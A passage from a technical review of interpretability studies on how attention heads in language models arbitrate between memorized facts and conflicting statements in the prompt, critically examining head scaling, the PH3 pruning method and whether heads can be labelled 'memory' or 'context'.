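Scaling up the context head should also favour the document, but it worked much less well. The document's share rose by about 12 points while the memorized share fell by about 20, so roughly 8 points went to answers that named neither city. The size of the factor was probably not the problem, since the appendix shows this head multiplied by 10.

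Shifting answers towards memory was even harder. Turning up the memory head raised the share of memorized answers from 43% to 50%, and turning down the context head did no better. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention alone may not be enough, because earlier work linked the facts a model learns in training to its feed-forward blocks. Turning up a head can pass on more of what those blocks supply, but it can't add a missing fact.

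Another explanation is that a memory head may lower the logit for "London" without raising the one for "Warsaw". The score that singled out head 7 is the difference between these two logits, so it comes out the same either way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that works mainly by lowering logits. When earlier layers favour a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and reduces the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. Reversing such a head would directly promote the word it normally suppresses. Strengthening it would make "London" less likely, but the model would answer "Warsaw" only if some other part of it supplied that word.

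Campregher and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. They took heads that favour the memorized answer and multiplied the attention these heads pay to the false answer in the prompt. In GPT-2, a factor of 10 raised the number of correct answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. But in 62% of the prompts the subject's name already contained the correct answer, as "Apple A5" contains "Apple". The model was right on 71% of those prompts and 23% of the rest, where 45% of its answers were neither the true nor the false one. When the researchers replaced the false statement with a true one, the share of correct answers fell below 70% in both models at a factor of 10. These heads therefore seem to work against copying in general, not just the copying of false statements. Nobody has run the same test on head 7 of Pythia-1.4b, so we don't know whether it behaves this way.

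The same asymmetry appears in newer models with a different intervention. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, averaged a model's internal vectors over irrelevant contexts and over relevant ones, then added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. A multiple of −3 made the models copy from a context they had previously ignored. Restoring recall took a much larger multiple, 30, which worked only at the tokens of the false answer and made the output markedly less fluent. It still raised Gemma2-2B's correct answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from near zero to 66%, so the memorized answer had remained available.

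### Common and rare facts

Before any intervention, Pythia-1.4b gave a country's real capital more often when the country was more common in its training data. A common city in the prompt, such as Beijing, was less likely to displace the memorized answer than a rare one, such as Palikir. Larger models favoured the memorized answer more, first for common countries and then for rarer ones. Fouilhé and colleagues mostly confirmed the effects of model size and frequency on 31 models, although the frequency effect vanished in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They did not rerun the head scaling.

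With the memory head at −0.7, the frequency effect disappeared and the shares of both answers were roughly level across the ten bins. This is partly because a memorized share of only 4% leaves little room for variation. The frequency effect remained when the context head was turned up. The model still leaned towards the memorized answer for common countries, and the document's city gained little when that city was common.

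The difference between the two heads might come from how much each contributes on different prompts. If the memory head adds more to the lead for well-known countries, reversing it removes the most where memory is strongest. A context head that adds about the same amount everywhere would shift all the bins together and leave the slope unchanged. This is a guess, and checking it would require measuring each head's contribution in each bin.

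### Geography in the head's weights

To find out what kind of information the memory head passes on, Yu and colleagues looked at its weights. A head's value and output matrices multiply into a single matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into a sum of simple parts:

$$W_O W_V = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each part measures how much of the direction $v_k$ is in the head's input and writes a proportional amount along the direction $u_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ sets the part's strength, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. The researchers compared each $u_k$ with the model's stored token vectors and listed the ten closest tokens.

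Many of the lists for the memory head concern places. The second contains "Italian", "Italy", "pasta" and "Naples", and the fifth contains "Guatemala", "Tampa" and "Brazil". A later list groups Greece with Athens, and another groups Japan with Singapore, Taiwan and Tokyo. The lists for a context head consist mostly of punctuation and word fragments. Yu and colleagues conclude that the memory head represents geographical information rather than truthfulness in general.

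The lists support a link with geography, but this was judged by eye, and several of the memory head's strongest directions give little more than letter pairs such as "WA" and "WM". The lists also can't show whether the head raises or lowers the words in them. Multiplying both $u_k$ and $v_k$ by −1 leaves the matrix unchanged, so the sign of each direction is arbitrary, and whether the head raises or lowers a word depends on what it reads from the prompt. A head that supplied capital cities and a head that suppressed copied place names could therefore produce similar lists.

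In another sample of prompts, the researchers found that head 11 in layer 11 could shift answers in much the same way, although its weights showed no clear geographic pattern. The case for specialization is stronger where the weights and the measured effects agree. Campregher and colleagues applied the same decomposition to the head in Pythia-6.9B that most favours memorized answers, and found words for places and languages. That head also had a strong effect on questions with answers of these kinds and very little on questions whose answer was an organization.

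### The same heads on CounterFact

A head that handles geography should be less useful for questions about products or people. Yu and colleagues tested this on CounterFact with the same heads and scaling factors, without further tuning. One of their prompts states that Google developed the Apple A5 processor and ends with "Apple A5 is created by" for the model to complete. They kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly without the false statement.

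The intervention failed on CounterFact. Turning down the memory head and turning up the context head each lowered the shares of both document answers and memorized answers, and invalid answers became more common than on the capitals. The researchers attribute this to CounterFact requiring names, dates and other things outside the memory head's domain.

That would explain why the document's share did not rise, but not fully why it fell. Scaling a head that had no part in answering a question about processors should have made little difference. The drop suggests that these heads have some other function on such prompts, or that scaling them by factors tuned for capitals makes their output interfere with either answer.

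The prompts also differ in form. On the capitals, most document answers came from the model restating the sentence in the prompt. A CounterFact prompt already contains the start of the answer, in different words from the false statement, so the model has less to restate. But CounterFact includes many questions about places and languages, and if the geography explanation is right, head 7 should still help on those. The published results give only overall shares, so they don't show whether the subject matter or the wording caused the failure.

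## What does pruning a few percent of the heads achieve?

Yu and colleagues adjusted one head at a time, whereas Jin and colleagues removed dozens at once. Their method, PH3 ("Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing"), zeroes the lowest-scoring few percent of heads and can make a model favour either source, depending on which score it uses. They tested it on eight models with between 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters.

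### Where the two answers compete

PH3 is based on an account of where in the model the two answers meet. Jin and colleagues had already found that attention matters most in the middle and late layers, at the last position of the prompt. To see what it contributes there, they compared the vector that each attention block adds with the model's vocabulary and checked whether the closest token was the answer the model gave. They called the share of matches the extraction rate. In GPT-2 XL, this rate was far higher for attention blocks than for feed-forward blocks, and most matches occurred in the second half of the network, layers 24 to 48.

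They then blocked the last position from attending to one part of the prompt at a time, over windows of nine layers. Blocking the requested attribute ("capital") made the answer less likely in the early to middle layers, and blocking the country named in the question did so slightly later. The model seems to move information about the question to the last position before it retrieves an answer.

From the middle layers on, when the model was going to answer "Warsaw", hiding "London" in the false statement made "Warsaw" more likely, and hiding "Poland" there made it less likely. So the last position gets the memorized answer largely from the country's name and the document's answer from the false city, and each weakens the other. GPT-J showed the same pattern.

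In a variant, the prompt contained a true statement about the capital followed by a false one. GPT-2 XL gave the true city 97.6% of the time, and blocking attention showed that it now copied this city from the statement instead of recovering it from the country's name. Jin and colleagues infer that attention can distinguish facts stored in the model from claims that appear only in the prompt. But the true statement comes first in their template, so a preference for the first city mentioned would give the same result.

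Blocking whole layers shows which positions matter, but not which heads. The heads with the highest gradient importance also favoured different answers, so Jin and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises where these late heads add their competing answers to the residual stream.

### The pruning rule

If separate heads carry the two answers, removing one group should let the other win. PH3 gives every head a context score and a memory score by path patching on World Capital. To make the model follow its document, it sorts the heads by context score $S_c^h$ and sets the scaling factors to

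$$\alpha_h = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S_c^h \text{ is among the lowest } k\% \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To favour memory, it does the same with the memory score. The heads at the bottom of each ranking work against the desired answer.

Jin and colleagues tried values of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 15 for $k$ and chose the best on 200 development examples. A value of 5 usually worked well for knowledge conflicts. This removes 60 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, about 22 of the 448 in GPT-J and 80 of the 1,600 in LLaMA2-13B.

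### Following the document

The main experiments use five datasets. World Capital contains the one-sentence conflicts, and in World Capital D a language model has rewritten the false sentence as a short document. The other three cover a place's official language, the country a city is in, and the continent a country is on. PH3 ranks heads on World Capital alone and uses that ranking to prune heads for all five datasets.

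On World Capital, the dataset also used to rank the heads, pruning raised the average share of document answers across the eight models from 50.3% to 88.8%. This is the paper's headline figure, but the simplest baseline came close. Adding a one-sentence instruction to use the context and ignore memory gave 85.3%, and it worked better than pruning for GPT-2 XL, Pythia-12B and LLaMA2-13B.

Another baseline is context-aware decoding, which runs the model with and without the document and amplifies the difference between the two sets of next-token scores. Averaging the published results over the eight models gives these shares of document answers:

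| Dataset | Unmodified | Instruction | Context-aware decoding | PH3 | PH3 and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 50% | 85% | 78% | 89% | 98% |
| World Capital D | 40% | 54% | 60% | 69% | 81% |
| Official Language | 73% | 85% | 89% | 87% | 94% |
| Country | 62% | 82% | 89% | 88% | 96% |
| Continent | 72% | 86% | 86% | 79% | 93% |

(The 86% for the instruction on Continent may be a point or two too high, because the printed shares for Pythia-6.9B add up to 107%.)

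PH3 clearly beats context-aware decoding on both capital datasets, but falls slightly behind on languages and countries and further behind on continents. Context-aware decoding gave more document answers in 15 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. None of the 15 was on World Capital, and four were with Pythia-12B. In another, LLaMA2-13B on World Capital D, context-aware decoding gave document answers 98.8% of the time, compared with 75.9% for PH3.

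Combining pruning with the instruction gives the highest average on every dataset, so the two seem to do partly different things. Jin and colleagues did not combine the instruction with context-aware decoding, so we can't tell whether the instruction works better with pruning or with that method.

### Returning to memory

The case for PH3 is stronger when it is used to make models answer from memory instead of from the context. On World Capital, it raised the share of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, while pruning the heads chosen by gradient importance raised it to only 72.1%. Instructing the models to ignore the context lowered the share to 20.8%, possibly because most of them had not been trained to follow instructions.

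Yu and colleagues had achieved only a rise from 43% to 50% by amplifying a memory head. Removing the heads that oppose the memorized answer therefore looks more effective than amplifying one that supports it. However, the comparison is somewhat skewed in PH3's favor, because Jin and colleagues kept only questions the model could answer without a document, whereas Yu and colleagues included countries whose capitals the model may never have learned.

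In this mode, memorized answers rose just as much on official languages, from 27% to 71%. They rose less on the other two relations, from 37% to 55% on countries and from 28% to 55% on continents.

Jin and colleagues take the transfer as evidence that PH3 finds "universal memory and context heads", but their five datasets can't establish that because they are all about geography. The single head that Yu and colleagues studied also seemed to handle places, and it failed on a broader range of questions. In a later test by Li and colleagues, the heads that PH3 found using data on capitals helped with official languages but not with the locations of company headquarters.

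### Answers from neither source

A fall in memorized answers does not have to mean a rise in document answers. Jin and colleagues report both as shares of all answers, so subtraction gives the share that matches neither:

$$\text{neither} = 100\% - \text{memorized} - \text{document}$$

On World Capital this share is small. After pruning for the document it averages 3.4%, compared with 13.4% under context-aware decoding, so the headline gain is mostly a real switch from one answer to the other. On World Capital D and Continent it averages about 12%, with some much larger values:

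| Model and dataset | Pruned to favour | Memorized answers | Document answers | Neither, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, World Capital D | Document | 74.8% → 34.4% | 25.2% → 30.0% | 35.6% |
| OPT-1.3B, World Capital D | Document | 36.3% → 7.9% | 63.7% → 69.6% | 22.5% |
| GPT-J, Continent | Document | 43.2% → 8.0% | 56.8% → 64.9% | 27.1% |
| OPT-1.3B, Continent | Document | 19.2% → 1.6% | 80.8% → 44.1% | 54.3% |
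| LLaMA2-13B, Continent | Memory | 5.6% → 11.9% | 93.3% → 45.4% | 42.7% |

Pruning reduced Pythia-6.9B's share of memorized answers by 40.4 points but raised its share of document answers by only 4.8 points. In OPT-1.3B, pruning meant to raise the share of document answers nearly halved it on questions about continents.

Both cases would count as successes under the memorization ratio of Longpre and colleagues, because it leaves out answers that match neither source. The ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.53 for Pythia-6.9B, and from 0.19 to 0.04 for OPT-1.3B on continents, which makes OPT-1.3B appear to follow the document almost perfectly. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), a study of conflicts in which the model receives the context as an image, avoids this problem by reporting the share of "neither" answers for its interventions.

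The instruction repaired much of the damage. With it, the pruned OPT-1.3B gave the document's continent 92.1% of the time, and the pruned Pythia-6.9B gave the document's capital 60.4% of the time, so these models could evidently still use the document. But OPT-1.3B had reached 93.3% with the instruction and no pruning, so pruning contributed nothing there.

Part of the increase in "neither" answers may come from how Jin and colleagues chose the test questions. In the unmodified models, the two shares add up to exactly 100% in 33 of the 40 cases and to at least 98.9% in the rest. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that 31% of Pythia-1.4b's answers named neither city. Keeping only questions the model can answer would lower that figure, but probably not to zero so consistently. Jin and colleagues may also have dropped questions on which the unmodified model gave a third answer. In that case,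 any intervention, good or bad, could only increase the share of "neither" answers.

### Does zeroing remove too much?

The way PH3 switches heads off may also produce stray answers. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average over some reference set of inputs and a part that varies with the input:

$$h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Zeroing a head removes both its average output and $\delta_h$, while replacing its output with the average removes only $\delta_h$. The average may carry information that is useful for all the prompts, such as that the answer should be a city.

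PH3's ranking does not test for this. Path patching swaps in the head's activation from a nearly identical prompt in which "London" is masked, so most of what the two prompts have in common stays in place. Pruning also deletes the common part. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zeroing can push a model well outside its usual range of activations and make its output noisy.

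*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) directly compared zeroing heads with replacing their outputs with averages, and found little difference. The researchers switched off the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by about 41% with zeroing and 36% with averages, a gap within the variation between runs. But five heads are only 0.5% of that model's 1,024. PH3 at $k = 5$ removes about 51 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA2-7B, and small disturbances could add up across that many.

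The PH3 results include no control that prunes an equal number of random heads, which would help separate the effect of removing heads that oppose the document from general damage to the model. Pruning heads chosen by gradient importance is a partial substitute. It raised the share of document answers on World Capital to only 55.5% on average, so the choice of heads clearly matters there.

However, pruning random heads is not always harmless. *Compressed Sensing* reports that zeroing five random heads lowered scores by about 6% on GSM8K, with wide variation, and by less than 3% on seven other tasks. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) studied how much of their training text language models, including GPT-2 XL, can recite word for word. Pruning random heads sometimes reduced recitation more than pruning the same number of carefully selected ones. Reciting a passage is different from recalling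 a fact such as a country's capital, but the result shows why a fall in memorized answers is weak evidence that the pruned heads specialized in memory.

### Questions with retrieved passages

Jin and colleagues also tried PH3 on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. For each question, the model received the top five passages from a search system, and at least one of the passages was relevant. They scored the answers by recall, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the response. The pruned heads were still chosen from the World Capital ranking.

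| Model | Unmodified | Instruction | PH3, $k = 1$ | PH3, $k = 3$ | PH3, $k = 5$ | PH3 with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 45.6 | 47.6 | 47.1 | 52.2 | 49.4 | 54.0 |
| GPT-J | 54.8 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 56.3 | 59.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 51.4 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 54.0 | 56.7 |

Context-aware decoding and pruning by gradient importance changed recall by at most 1.2 points, usually downwards. With PH3, pruning 3% of the heads worked best in all three models, and pruning 5% lost some of the gain. One possible explanation is that the first few dozen heads pruned mostly interfere with the model's use of the passages, while the next ones are needed for longer text. If so, the setting that suits one-sentence conflicts prunes too many heads for real passages.

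Jin and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.2 points, but that figure matches PH3 combined with the instruction. On average, pruning alone adds 4.8 points and the instruction alone adds 2.4. GPT-2 XL raises the first average, gaining 6.6 points from pruning compared with 3.8 for GPT-J and 4.0 for OPT-2.7B. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Comparing methods on the same questions is usually more precise than that, so gains of this size are probably real, though the paper gives no error estimates.

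This is the most practical result in the paper, since pruning heads chosen using artificial sentences about capitals still helped with ordinary questions. However, it tests context faithfulness only indirectly, because the passages are unaltered. The correct answer often matches what the model learned in training, and the recall score is the same whichever source the answer came from. Hagström and colleagues later tested PH3 on realistic text, with separate scores for conflicting and irrelevant passages, and got much less favourable results.

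### What Jin and colleagues leave open

They acknowledge that recalling a single fact is a simple task. Their analysis does not cover documents with irrelevant material, or questions that require reasoning from both memory and context. They also expect components smaller than heads to play a part in knowledge conflicts.

Jin and colleagues are also concerned about side effects. A head that works against the document's answer about Poland may also help the model keep track of relations across a long text, and pruning removes all of the head's functions. They write that the impact on the model's original capabilities "remains unexplored", and they propose looking for subtler interventions. They also suggest that pruning heads to make a model rely on its memory could protect it against prompt injection, but their experiments use false facts, not planted instructions.

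## Can a head be labelled as belonging to memory or to context?

Pruning a head helps a model follow its documents only if, on the inputs the model will receive, that head pushes the output away from what the document says. Jin and colleagues measured the heads' effects using one-sentence statements about capitals, but the names "memory head" and "context head" suggest that the heads play these roles in general.

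People can mean three things when they call a head a memory head or a context head. They may mean its average effect over one dataset, where a memory head makes the memorized answer more likely relative to the document's answer. They may mean that this effect is stable when the subject, wording or length of the prompt changes. Or they may mean that the head has an exclusive role, so that a memory head retrieves memorized facts and does nothing else that matters.

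A head's average effect can hide opposite effects on different prompts. Suppose removing a head lowers the probability of the memorized answer by 0.3 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.1 on the other half. The average is a fall of 0.1, so the head counts as a memory head even though removing it makes the memorized answer more likely on half the prompts. The average also depends on the dataset. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, sorted 10,000 CounterFact prompts for GPT-2 into 26 subject categories. Two categories, vehicles and computers, accounted for more than half the prompts, so a head's average effect on that set mostly reflects those two subjects.

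Even a perfectly stable effect would not establish an exclusive role, because the head could also do work that none of the prompts test.

### Evidence in favour of labels

Jin and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, the heads they ranked highest for memory wrote different answers from those they ranked highest for context. They concluded that the two kinds "may serve in a mutually exclusive capacity" during knowledge conflicts. The finding is good evidence of an average effect, because it comes from a different measurement than the gradients used to select the heads. But each group contains 60 heads, and some could favour the opposite answer from their group as a whole. Jin and colleagues also accept that the heads may have other functions, so their claim of exclusivity covers only the choice between the two answers.

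Kahardipraja and colleagues provide broader evidence. They used NQ-Swap to choose in-context and parametric heads, then disabled them on both NQ-Swap and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling 20 heads of the relevant kind cut recall by 14% to 64%, depending on the test, and disabling 100 cut it by 44% to 69%. Disabling random heads made almost no difference. Disabling the heads chosen on NQ-Swap also cut recall on TriviaQA, which supports a stable effect across two sets of ordinary questions.

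Disabling the parametric heads did little harm when the model had a document. When the document contained an altered answer, the model gave that answer slightly more often. This is what we would expect if the label is right, because disabling heads that supply memorized answers should make the model rely more on the document.

The researchers also tested what the heads could do when moved or redirected. Two of the tests used function vectors, which here are the outputs of individual heads, saved on one prompt and inserted into another. The experiments used short biographies of real people:

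1. For task heads, the researchers gave the model a biography followed by a question, such as where the person was educated. They saved the heads' outputs at the last position and inserted them, amplified two or three times, at the end of another person's biography with no question. The model then answered the missing question about the new person.
2. For parametric heads, they saved outputs from an unfinished sentence such as "John Backus was born in" and inserted them into a question about someone else. When the question asked for Helena Bonham Carter's occupation, Llama-3.1-8B answered "computer scientist", which was Backus's occupation.
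3. For retrieval heads, they hid the title of a poem in a biography and greatly increased the heads' attention to it. The model then wrote out the title.

The table gives recall when the researchers used random heads and when they used the chosen ones.

| Heads tested | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task heads | 18.0 → 94.8 | 9.5 → 88.5 | 7.5 → 88.0 |
| Parametric heads | 6.7 → 38.8 | 13.0 → 44.0 | 6.8 → 34.8 |
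| Retrieval heads | 15.9 → 93.5 | 8.6 → 97.0 | 3.9 → 87.4 |

In the Backus example, the original sentence was about his birthplace, so the heads' outputs carried more about him than that sentence needed. However, the parametric heads succeeded less than half the time, and the result doesn't show that they store the facts themselves. They could be passing on what feed-forward blocks had already added to the stream.

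These tests show that the heads can do the jobs their names suggest, but the researchers compared them only with random heads. To find out whether each type of head does only its own job, they would need to test it on the other type's job, for example by checking whether the outputs of retrieval heads can also carry memorized facts from one prompt to another.

In an experiment closer to a direct comparison, Kahardipraja and colleagues took prompts where both the document's answer and the memorized one were among the model's ten most likely next tokens. They used a linear classifier to predict which source a token came from, based on how strongly each retrieval head's output favoured it. Given a random answer from each source, the classifier ranked the two correctly 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. Retrieval heads as a group therefore treat the two sources differently, but individual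 heads were less consistent, and some became highly active only occasionally.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) partly supports this distinction across a wider range of architectures. It compares tasks that require memorized knowledge with tasks that require understanding supplied text. In all but one of the models, different heads carried the function vectors for the two kinds of task. The heads for memorized knowledge were consistent from task to task, while those for supplied text were more spread out. If this holds more widely, a compact set of memory heads may be easier to define than one of context heads.

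### Reading the question

The strict division between memory heads and context heads fails even in the work of Kahardipraja and colleagues, because some of their in-context heads seem to process the question. A model has to do this whether it answers from the document or from memory, so such a head belongs to neither source.

In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, some task heads had scores on the parametric side. Kahardipraja and colleagues repeated the transplant using only the task heads that were also strong in-context heads. On the date-of-birth question, success fell from 99% to 22% in Gemma-2-9B and from 97% to 77% in Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the loss may come from using fewer heads, but the heads outside the strong in-context group evidently helped to transfer the question.

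### Heads that change sides

Li and colleagues directly tested whether a head's effect is stable. They used Gemma-2b and questions about capitals that it answered correctly without a document. They then removed parts of the model on three kinds of input: the plain question, a substitution conflict and a coherent conflict.

Their first experiment removed the attention block, the feed-forward block or both from one layer at a time. Nearly every removal made the memorized answer less likely on plain questions and more likely on coherent conflicts. Results on substitution conflicts were mixed. Removing the attention block made the memorized answer more likely on all three kinds of input in only 6 of the 26 layers. Removing the feed-forward block did so in one layer, and removing both did so in none.

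These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The memorized answer starts out very likely on the plain questions, because the researchers kept only those the model got right. In coherent conflicts, its probability starts at only about 0.03. Almost any damage to the model could lower a high probability and raise a very low one. Each attention block also contains several heads, so the block's overall effect can change even if each head keeps the same role.

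The results for individual heads are more informative. Li and colleagues took the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the document's answer in substitution conflicts, then removed the same heads in coherent conflicts. The table shows the average change in each answer's probability.

| Head removed | Substitution: document's answer | Substitution: memorized answer | Coherent: document's answer | Coherent: memorized answer |
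|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Pruning head 3 in layer 9 based on the short-prompt results would make the model follow short false statements more often and false paragraphs less often. Picking the four largest effects out of many usually exaggerates them, so we should expect smaller effects on a second test. But this exaggeration alone would not produce a reversal as large as −0.17.

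The paper calls these four heads "context heads" in substitution conflicts, which makes the result harder to follow. Removing them makes the document's answer more likely, so their presence makes it less likely. By the definition used for pruning, they are memory heads on the short prompts, and two of them become context heads on the paragraphs. The paper describes the opposite switch, apparently because it names the heads after the effect of removing them.

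The table also suggests that these heads' effects have little to do with memory. Removing head 0 in layer 8 raised the probability of the document's answer by 0.18 in substitution conflicts but lowered that of the memorized answer by only 0.03. The other 0.15 must have come from tokens that begin neither answer. Most of the gain from removing head 6 in layer 15 or head 5 in layer 13 also came from such tokens. These heads favour memory relative to the document, but mainly by making the document's answer less likely.

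Fouilhé and colleagues conclude from this result that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not steer a model reliably. The practical warning seems right, but the change is not slight, because the two kinds of prompt also differ in length and format. Li and colleagues report this comparison for only four heads, two of which switched, on one subject and in one model, so we don't know what proportion of heads behave like this.

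Smaller changes in wording seem to matter less. Campregher and colleagues used prompts that begin with "Redefine", followed by a false statement and the start of the same sentence. They replaced "Redefine" with nine alternatives, including "Update" and "This is true". The most influential heads in GPT-2 kept favouring the same answer, although the strength of their effect varied somewhat. When the researchers changed the structure of the sentences, strengthening the heads that favoured memory still produced more correct answers.

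### How one head can do both jobs

Li and colleagues attribute the switches to a "superposition of contextual information and parametric memory", in which a single head contributes to both and the input determines which contribution is larger. They show how this could work in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer.

The model must learn two tasks. In factual recall, the input contains a subject, such as "Poland", and the model must produce the fact associated with it. In induction, a copying task, a trigger word appears twice and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. For example, if the trigger is "is", the model should follow "is London … is" with "London". Inputs for both tasks end with the trigger word, so an induction input that also contains a subject could prompt the model to do either task.

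The first head marks each position with the token that came before it, so the position of "London" now carries the information that it follows "is". The second head does the rest. Two matrices describe it:

$$W_{KQ} = C_1\,\phi'(q)\,\phi(q)^\top + C_2 \sum_{s} \phi(s)\,\phi(q)^\top$$

$$W_{OV} = C_3 \sum_{k} u_k\,\phi(k)^\top + C_4 \sum_{s} u_{G(s)}\,\phi(s)^\top$$

Here $q$ is the trigger word, $\phi(x)$ is the vector for token $x$, and $\phi'(q)$ marks the position after the trigger. The vector $u_x$ raises the logit of $x$, and $G(s)$ is the memorized answer for subject $s$. The first matrix determines where the head attends. $C_1$ sets how strongly it attends to the token after the trigger, and $C_2$ how strongly it attends to the subject. The second matrix determines what the head writes. $C_3$ sets how strongly it copies an ordinary token $k$, and $C_4$ how strongly it maps a subject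 to its memorized answer.

When an input of $T$ tokens contains both a copyable answer and a subject, the two logits are approximately

$$\ell_{\text{copy}} = \frac{e^{C_1} C_3}{e^{C_1} + e^{C_2} + T - 2}, \qquad \ell_{\text{recall}} = \frac{e^{C_2} C_4}{e^{C_1} + e^{C_2} + T - 2}$$

Both fractions have the same denominator, so the model copies if $e^{C_1}C_3$ is larger and recalls if $e^{C_2}C_4$ is larger. The exponentials come from the softmax in the attention weights, and the $T-2$ stands for the remaining tokens, each of which gets a small share of the attention.

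Take an input of 12 tokens with $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = 1$ and $C_3 = 4$. The head puts a weight of 0.37 on the copyable answer, 0.14 on the subject and 0.50 on everything else. Now compare two countries that differ only in how strongly the head has learned their capitals:

| | Little-known country | Well-known country |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of recall, $C_4$ | 6 | 12 |
| Copying term, $e^{C_1}C_3$ | 29.6 | 29.6 |
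| Recall term, $e^{C_2}C_4$ | 16.3 | 32.6 |
| Logit of the document's answer | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Logit of the memorized answer | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| Answer given | Document's | Memorized |

The head attends to the same places in both cases, and most of its attention to the two sources goes to the document. Yet it favours the document's answer by 0.66 for the little-known country and the memorized answer by 0.15 for the well-known one. A researcher would therefore label it a context head after testing only little-known countries and a memory head after testing only well-known ones. Li and colleagues note that the strengths should vary between inputs in practice, which would fit the finding that models are less likely to abandon memorized answers when the facts are common.

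The text can also change a head's role. If the trigger and the false answer appeared twice, the copying term would double to 59.1, and the document's answer would outscore the recalled one even for the well-known country. A longer paragraph might change a real head's role in a similar way, though such paragraphs also repeat the country's name, which would strengthen recall. The second head's role also depends on the first head. Without the first head's marks, nothing directs the second head's attention to the copyable answer in particular, so it mostly recalls facts.

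### What the proof says about real models

The construction proves that one head can serve both memory and context, in which case neither label would describe it fully. Li and colleagues also argue that standard training encourages such heads. They prove that gradient descent, the usual training method, can produce the second layer from scratch. But the proof assumes that the first layer already works perfectly, that all token vectors are perpendicular, and that the attention has no softmax. It also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which may store much of a real model's factual knowledge.

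More importantly, the model has only one head in its second layer, so copying and recall cannot be split between heads there. Real models have many heads in each layer, and the proof doesn't show whether training would put both jobs in one head or divide them. Repeating the analysis with two heads in the second layer would be a useful test.

The toy conflict is also simpler than a real one. The tokens the model can copy and the capitals it can recall come from separate lists, so the copied token is never another capital. Real heads operate on tokens that can be both. In the Poland prompt, for example, "London" is also the memorized answer to another question.

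Even so, scaling a head may be too imprecise, because in the model the two jobs use different terms in the matrices, but multiplying the head's output by 0.5 halves both. Labels might fit parts of a head better than whole heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes separating such functions within one head as an open research problem. It also notes that removing a head can show that the head matters but not what it does.

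### A head's effect and its job

Two heads can favour the same answer in different ways. In GPT-2 Small, *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) finds that head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 supply 33% and 37% of the heads' total contribution against the false answer in the prompt. Both are memory heads by their effect. But the paper links them to the suppression of copying, and Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed that such heads attend to the false answer in the prompt, as context heads do. They mostly lower the false answer's logit and leave the memorized answer's logit largely unchanged.

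When the document is true, a head that retrieved memorized facts would support the correct answer, but in tests by Campregher and colleagues these heads worked against it. The label "memory head" therefore fits their behaviour only when the document conflicts with what the model has memorized.

Some models may also have few heads specialized enough to label. Dotsinski and colleagues found much weaker specialization in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-2 or Pythia-6.9B. In Llama, one head (layer 27, head 20) strongly favoured the false answer, but support for the memorized answer was spread across many heads.

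### Labels with a stated range

Labels can still help someone steer a model if a head's effect is predictable on the inputs that matter, even if the head has no exclusive role. Head 3 in layer 9 of Gemma-2b is a memory head for one-sentence conflicts about capitals and a context head for the paragraphs that Li and colleagues used. Both labels are accurate, and each could guide an intervention on the type of input it describes. Head 6 in layer 15 worked against the document in both forms, so its label can cover both. Li and colleagues apply the same idea in their method, which keeps only heads whose effect has the same direction in every type of conflict tested.

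A usable label has to name the model, the kind of input and the change that produced the measured effect. For a system that answers from retrieved web pages, the measurements should come from such pages, including some that agree with the model's memory. Whether the head also does other things is a separate question, which matters for predicting what else the model will lose when someone prunes it.

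## Why do helpful interventions cancel out, and does running the model twice help?

Even when removing each of several heads helps on its own, removing them all can work worse than removing only the best few. Li and colleagues found this in Gemma-2b when they tried to restore the memorized answer in coherent conflicts about capitals. They ranked heads on a few of the prompts by how much removing each one raised that answer's probability, then removed the top heads together on the remaining prompts.

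| Heads removed | Probability of the memorized answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top one | 0.12 |
| Top three | 0.24 |
| Top ten | 0.14 |

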